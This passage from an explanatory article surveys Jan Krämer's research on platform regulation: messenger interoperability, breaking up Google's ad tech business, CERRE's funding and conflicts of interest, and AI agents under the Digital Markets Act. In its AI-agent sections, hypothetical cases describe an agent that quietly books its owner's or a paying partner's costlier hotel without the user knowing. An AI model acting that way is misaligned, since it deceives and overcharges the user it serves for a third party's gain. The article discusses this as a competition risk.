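Suppose 1,000 people all have the large app and 200 of them also have a small one. Of these 200, 50 prefer the small app and the other 150 installed it only to reach those 50. Once the two apps are linked, the 150 can delete the small one, which leaves it with 50 users. It can then no longer win the others over by showing them a new feature. Linking also benefits people who like the small app, because they can now use it for all their conversations. The small app gains users overall only if more than 150 of the remaining 800 people install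 it for that reason. This seems unlikely if they could have installed it before with almost no effort while keeping the large app for everyone else.

The result depends on how easily people use two services side by side. If they mostly stick to one, few would delete the small app once the services were linked, and the usual argument for interoperability is stronger. Bourreau and Krämer discussed social networks in a CERRE report of February 2026. Keeping two profiles up to date takes more effort than having two messengers on a phone, so the objection to interoperability may be weaker for social networks.

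The DMA limits the harm by requiring only the gatekeeper to open its messenger, and only when a smaller service asks. A small messenger that expects to lose users can therefore stay separate, but it cannot stop other small messengers from linking to the gatekeeper's, which may make them more attractive.

Krämer's group also studies the effect on innovation. A small service that relies on access to a large service's users may have less reason to improve. The two services also need a common technical standard, and features outside it work only among a service's own users.

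### Breaking up Google's advertising business

Krämer is cautious about linking messaging services and opposed a general ban on discrimination, but for online advertising he favours one of the most drastic remedies available. When a news site loads, software auctions its advertising space in a fraction of a second. The publisher uses one tool to sell the space, advertisers use another to buy it, and an exchange brings them together. Google is a leading provider of all three.

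Another invented example shows the conflict of interest. A rival exchange offers €5.00 for a space and keeps 10 percent, which leaves the publisher €4.50. Google's exchange offers €4.80 and keeps 20 percent, which leaves €3.84. A neutral selling tool would send the sale to the rival. If Google owns the tool and steers the sale to its own exchange, Google earns €0.96 and the publisher gets €0.66 less.

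*Evaluating Structural and Behavioral Remedies for Anticompetitive Conducts in the Ad Tech Ecosystem* (2025), by Witte and Krämer, compares two remedies for Google's steering. A behavioural remedy would forbid the steering but let Google keep its ad tech tools, while a structural remedy would remove the motive by making Google sell one of them. Krämer lectured on the subject in Amsterdam in May 2025. In June he told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that regulation alone would not be enough. "Something has to be broken up," he said, according to the University of Passau, and he welcomed the European Parliament's idea of forcing Google to split off parts of its business.

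The practical case for a sale is that nobody can easily check millions of auctions a second for favouritism. But one company may run connected tools more cheaply or faster than several can, and a mistaken sale is hard to undo. Krämer's call for a break-up concerns a single company in a single market, so it is compatible with his 2017 report, which opposed one rule for all platforms and warned about platforms that own competing services.

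### Advice to public authorities

According to his CV, Krämer also advises authorities directly, including the European Commission, the German economics ministry, the Dutch competition and consumer authority ACM, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. In 2022 the German Federal Network Agency published a study on interoperability rules for digital services that he wrote with seven co-authors.

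That agency appointed him to its expert group on regulation from 1 January 2026. The group is independent, and its members publish statements on energy, telecommunications, post and transport, and increasingly on platforms and AI. The agency is central to applying the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act in Germany. According to the University of Passau, Krämer said he wanted to help base the regulation of digital infrastructure on "sound economic analyses".

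### Who pays for the reports

Companies affected by the rules help fund CERRE's work. Membership fees made up 46 percent of its revenue in 2024, and the rest came from contributions to research projects. The portability report names Facebook and the UK communications regulator Ofcom as the organisations that gave "support and/or input". The May 2021 report on the DMA names five regulators and eight companies: Apple, Booking.com, Deutsche Telekom, Mediaset, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Spotify and Vodafone. The 2017 report mentions only "a number of CERRE members". Deutsche Telekom also financed two of Krämer's earlier projects, and his CERRE biography mentions consulting for leading telecommunications and internet companies without naming them.

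CERRE has published rules to protect its academics. Sponsors may comment on a draft, and the authors must consider the comments but may reject them. A senior academic reviews every report. Companies and regulators have equal rights as members, and most steering committees include organisations with conflicting interests. CERRE names the supporters of each project, and its academics must declare conflicts of interest.

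These safeguards protect a report's conclusions better than its choice of topic. According to CERRE's *FAQs*, members "play a central role in shaping" the research programme, so a topic that no member cares about may never become a project. The rules on contact are also inconsistent. Under CERRE's policy, sponsors and academics communicate only through its staff, but its 2026 brochure offers steering committee members the chance to "engage directly with the academic authors". When Krämer leads a project, he is also one of the directors who guarantee its quality, which makes the outside reviewer more important.

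The mix of supporters also matters. Apple and Spotify have fought for years over Apple's app store rules, so a report that both support is unlikely to suit either completely. The portability report had no such balance between companies. According to the 2026 brochure, regulators do not sponsor projects. If that was already the practice in 2020, Facebook was the only one of the report's two supporters that could have paid. Yet Krämer's proposal to include observed behaviour would make Facebook hand over more data. A sceptic could answer that Facebook might well prefer portability to a stricter duty to share data in bulk.

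Other funders have opposite interests. CERRE (2021) disclosed a €25,000 donation from DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that would gain if Google had to share its search data. Krämer's recommendations therefore help some of CERRE's funders and hurt others, so readers cannot tell whether money influenced them just by looking at who benefits. Readers can check the arguments, and several of these, including those on platform discrimination and data portability, also passed peer review at academic journals. Undisclosed consulting is harder to check. CERRE began requiring declarations of conflicting interests only in October 2021, after it had published the portability report and the two assessments of the DMA.

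## AI agents and the Digital Markets Act, 2024 to 2026

Krämer's most recent CERRE work is about AI agents, which plan and act through other software to pursue a user's goal with little supervision. An agent that picks apps and websites for its user could weaken the companies that now control access to customers, or strengthen one of them. Krämer studies this with Friso Bostoen, a competition lawyer at Tilburg University, and their view of the DMA has become more favourable. In *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* (2024), they found it unclear whether the DMA covers agents at all. In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025), they called the law "surprisingly ready". They reach the same conclusion in their 2026 article in the Journal of Competition Law & Economics, according to the University of Passau's *New Publication*.

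### What agents learn and what they need

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent plans several steps, uses tools such as a browser or a payment service, remembers earlier tasks and carries on without new instructions. Bostoen and Krämer treat the difference as a matter of degree. An agent's provider can rent the underlying AI model from another company but has to build the software that plans the steps and turns the model's output into clicks and bookings.

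Their 2025 report describes prototypes, such as OpenAI's Operator, which looked at the screen and clicked as a person would. Agents have since become ordinary products. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a 2026 white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics, mentions the AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, and shopping inside ChatGPT.

Bostoen and Krämer expect data-driven network effects to be stronger for AI agents than for chatbots, where some economists expected them to be weak because companies train the models in advance on existing data. Companies now use people's feedback to train a second model that evaluates the first one's output, and more feedback makes those evaluations better. Records of real conversations are also useful training material, and an agent that acts as a personal assistant needs information about its user's tastes.

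Bostoen and Krämer discuss two ways that an AI agent's learning can affect competition. Suppose an agent is booking a trip for a user. It may discover that a railway's booking page only works if it enters the date first, which helps every later user. This is a network effect and can tip a market towards one agent. The agent may also learn that the user refuses to travel before eight, which helps only her. This makes it harder for her to switch agents, a problem she could solve by taking her data with her. Bostoen and Krämer don't measure either effect, and they acknowledge that the data probably has diminishing returns, as it does in search.

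To book the trip, the agent needs her calendar, her location, a browser or travel apps, and a way to pay. It may also need control over power management to keep working in the background. The phone's operating system controls most of this access. The prototypes relied on a browser because it can open any website, which gives an agent some of what it needs.

### Two risks on one trip

Bostoen and Krämer's more immediate concern is foreclosure, in which a company shuts out a rival's agent. Suppose the company behind the phone's operating system has its own agent, which reads the consultant's calendar and books everything. A rival agent on the same phone cannot open the calendar, so she has to type in her dates. She will probably stay with the built-in agent even if the rival finds better trips. The company has denied its rival an input, the calendar data, and has also taken the easiest route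 to customers by preinstalling its own agent. Providers of AI models could similarly foreclose agents by letting other companies build on their models and later cutting them off.

The more distant risk is foreclosure by an agent. Suppose most people use the built-in agent, and its owner also runs a hotel booking site. The same room costs €200 on a rival site and €215 on the owner's. A search engine that put the owner's site first would still show both prices, and some people would scroll down. The agent books the room for €215 and sends a confirmation. The consultant pays €15 too much and the rival site loses a sale, and neither may find out.

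Bostoen and Krämer think the temptation is greatest when users pay nothing for the agent, because its provider then has to earn money from someone else. They call an agent with this much influence a possible "super-gatekeeper". Scholars feared the same of voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, but it did not happen. Agents are a more plausible candidate because they can handle the whole purchase.

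### The duties that already exist

Several of the DMA's duties would help the consultant, but some of them apply only if the Commission has designated the agent itself.

| Duty | Effect on the Vienna trip | What the Commission must have designated |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3), removal | She can delete the built-in agent, unless it is essential to the phone | The operating system |
| Article 6(3), choice screen | The phone asks her to choose between several agents | The operating system and the same company's agent |
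| Article 6(7), interoperability | A rival agent can use the calendar as the built-in one does | The operating system |
| Article 6(5), ranking | The agent may not favour its owner's hotel site | The agent |
| Article 6(9), data portability | She can take her requests and travel history to another agent | The agent |

The Commission designated Apple's iOS, Google's Android and Microsoft's Windows in 2023, so most of the protection against the first risk is already in force. The main exception is the choice screen. When Bostoen and Krämer wrote their 2024 paper, the Commission had designated no virtual assistant, so no company had to offer a choice of agents. A phone company might also avoid this duty by installing a partner's agent. Apple, for example, built OpenAI's ChatGPT into its devices. Bostoen and Krämer argue that the law should treat a close partner's agent as the phone company's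 own.

Article 6(7) matters most for the first risk and will be the hardest to enforce. The closest precedent is the effort to open iPhones to other companies' browser engines, the software that displays web pages. An agent needs that access and more, and it acts on its own, so the security risks are greater. The DMA lets the operating system's owner take strictly necessary measures to protect its system, so the owner can dispute access to each feature on security grounds.

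The authors changed their minds about data portability. In 2024 they read Article 6(9) as covering what a user tells an agent but not what the agent replies. In 2025 they wanted it to cover both, so that the consultant could take whole conversations with her. A competitor could then train its own model on the replies and catch up without the same investment, but they accept this drawback for the sake of contestability.

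Article 6(10) gives businesses access to data about their dealings with customers on a platform. The 2025 report's summary lists it among the useful duties, but according to the detailed analysis it fits agents poorly, because the hotel already has the data if an agent books directly, and the website has it if the agent books through one. This reasoning leaves out trips for which the agent considered the hotel but chose a different one. Only the agent's provider has data on those trips, and the hotel could learn a lot from it.

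### Why they prefer "virtual assistant"

The duties that address the second risk apply only if the agent fits a category in the DMA, and Bostoen and Krämer assume that the Commission can place a service in only one. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Read literally, this definition fits an agent well.

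However, lawmakers seem to have been thinking of voice assistants. In 2024 Bostoen and Krämer considered this a real obstacle and thought a new category would be legally safer. By 2025 they gave it little weight, because lawmakers had agreed on the definition in closed negotiations and never published their reasons.

They also prefer the virtual assistant category because it brings the right duties. If the Commission designated the consultant's agent as a virtual assistant, the provider would have to let her change the default hotel site and would have to open the agent to other companies' devices. Designation as a search engine would not bring the first duty, and designation as a browser would not bring the second. The ban on self-preferencing would also apply to a virtual assistant, even if it showed her only one hotel. These are good reasons for wanting the category, but a court would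 give more weight to the Act's wording.

The DMA's size thresholds also apply to virtual assistants. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years in a row. An annex to the law counts only developers who make software available through a virtual assistant as its business users.

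Suppose an agent has 60 million monthly users in the EU and books with 200,000 hotels and transport companies, but only 4,000 of them have built a connection to it. Under the annex, it has 4,000 business users and misses the threshold. If the Commission counted every business the agent deals with, as it does for websites in a search engine's index, the agent would have 200,000. Bostoen and Krämer think the Commission could read the annex this way, but admit that this takes "a bit of a leap". They recommend that the Commission amend the annex, which doesn't require new legislation. They would leave the definition of a virtual assistant alone until agents regularly act on needs they infer rather than on requests.

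### Three duties they would extend

Article 5(7) forbids gatekeepers from requiring other businesses to use their payment services, identification services or browser engines. Bostoen and Krämer would add virtual assistants to this list. Otherwise the owner of an operating system could require a railway company to connect its app to the built-in agent, which would give that agent an advantage over other agents. Meta, which supported both CERRE papers, has kept Apple's AI features out of its own apps and would benefit from this change.

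Article 6(11) requires a designated search engine to share anonymised data about searches, rankings and clicks with other search engines. Bostoen and Krämer propose extending this duty to designated virtual assistants. This is their only proposal that directly addresses learning across users, because rivals would see what people ask the leading agent and how they react to its suggestions. But the consultant's request contains her dates, destination and perhaps her budget, so it is harder to anonymise than a search for "hotel Vienna". Competitors already complain that Google removes most of the useful data from what it shares.

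They are more tentative about Article 6(12), which requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks. Adding cloud computing to that list would stop a designated cloud provider with its own agent from treating rival agents worse than its own. The Commission had not designated any cloud service when the report came out, so the change would have had no immediate effect.

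### Agents that conclude contracts

In *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* (2025), Jan-Frederick Göhsl, who teaches private law at the University of Münster, accepts that the DMA applies to an agent built into a designated service. But he argues that the law's listed categories leave out the agents that matter most, standalone ones that conclude contracts for their users.

Both sides agree that such an agent is usually not an online intermediation service, the category for marketplaces and booking sites. That category requires a contract between the platform and the seller, and an agent can buy from a hotel's website without one. They disagree about what it means for a virtual assistant to give "access to other services". Göhsl starts from the same annex, which for browsers counts businesses whose websites people visit, but for virtual assistants mentions only software developers. He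 concludes that "services" means software connected to the assistant. On his reading, an agent that books a room through a hotel's web form is only performing its own service, so it doesn't give the consultant access to another one.

Bostoen and Krämer treat the annex as a problem of how to count business users, while Göhsl takes it as evidence of what a virtual assistant is and concludes that the agent falls outside the law however many business users it has. If he is right, amending the annex may not be enough, because the Commission can change how it measures the thresholds but cannot add a new kind of service to the list by itself.

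Under Göhsl's reading, an agent that books a room through the hotel's connected app could be a virtual assistant, but one that books the same room through the hotel's website would not be. The consultant and the hotel would notice no difference, and the provider could choose the route that kept it outside the Act. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted this, which favours the broader reading. But that reading is uncertain enough that a company facing designation would probably challenge it in court.

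Göhsl suggests that lawmakers could either add a general definition covering any service that connects users with businesses and can influence many of them, or let the Commission extend the list, as the AI Act allows for high-risk uses of AI. Bostoen and Krämer would have the Commission designate agents as virtual assistants first and ask lawmakers for a clearer definition later. This would be faster if the courts accept it, but could cause years of delay if they do not.

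### New companies and early intervention

The ICLE paper argues that the DMA rests on an outdated picture of digital markets. The act was written for large platforms that compete with the businesses depending on them, and many of its duties stop such platforms from favouring their own services. A new agent company could control access to customers without owning a hotel site or any other service to favour, so adding agents to the DMA's list of core platform services would not be enough. ICLE also doubts that one company will win the whole market, citing weak network effects in AI models and the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic despite the data held by large incumbents.

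Bostoen and Krämer's report answers part of this. ICLE's evidence on network effects concerns the underlying models, whereas Bostoen and Krämer expect the effects to come from agents that learn through use. OpenAI's success shows that a newcomer could enter before anyone had a dominant agent, but it is weaker evidence that one could enter afterwards. The DMA also normally applies only after a company has had high user numbers for three years, and the company can still argue that its market is open to competition.

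ICLE has the better argument on ownership. Suppose the agent's provider owns no hotel site, but an outside site pays it €20 for every booking. The consultant again gets the more expensive room. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers to favour their own services, but this site belongs to someone else. The provider must still rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions, though Bostoen and Krämer themselves doubt that anyone can verify this for a neural network. They also recognise that a provider may favour a third party under an agreement. Their conclusion that the second risk needs no new duties is therefore too optimistic.

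On a panel at a competition conference in Hamburg, Krämer argued for acting early. According to the University of Passau's *Prof. Jan Krämer discusses digital market power at the 13th Competition Day*, he warned that regulation could come too late because authorities often intervene only once a market has become entrenched. ICLE also sees this danger but worries that rules made too soon would discourage experiments with new products.

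ICLE and Krämer disagree less than it appears. ICLE accepts that the DMA can deal with existing gatekeepers that build agents into their products, and Krämer's first risk concerns these same companies. The DMA also lets the Commission impose some duties on a new agent company as an "emerging gatekeeper" before the three years are up. Bostoen and Krämer saw no immediate need for this in 2025. For them, early intervention mainly means keeping phones and computers open to rival agents.

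### The Commission's review and the Google decisions

The Commission had to review the DMA by May 2026. According to ICLE, the Commission found the law fit for purpose and proposed no amendments. This matches Bostoen and Krämer's overall verdict, but the Commission did not take up their proposed changes to the duties. It concentrated on AI within the services of existing gatekeepers, so the review did little to settle whether a standalone agent is a virtual assistant. Commission staff conceded, in a document ICLE quotes, that the law cannot solve every competition problem in AI, and they left new kinds of conduct to competition law.

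On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted two decisions on how Google must comply. The first, on Android and Article 6(7), came from a case the Commission had opened to give other companies' AI services the same Android features as Google's own services, including its AI assistant Gemini. This is the consultant's calendar problem, and the Commission dealt with it through an operating system it had already designated, as Bostoen and Krämer had expected. The decision is the best evidence for their claim about the first risk. But Article 6(7) had applied to Android since March 2024, so the Commission took more than two years to turn the general duty into specific instructions for AI.

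The second decision, on Article 6(11), lets AI chatbots with search functions receive Google's search data, as other search engines do. A company building a rival AI travel agent could, for example, learn which hotels people click on after searching Google for a quiet room in Vienna.

Bostoen and Krämer's proposal for the same article would make designated assistants share their own data. If the Commission designated Gemini, Google would have to share what people ask Gemini and how they respond. The difference will matter more if people book more trips through agents and fewer through search engines, because search data would then reveal less about what travellers want. The July decision cannot create this duty, which would require amending the DMA.
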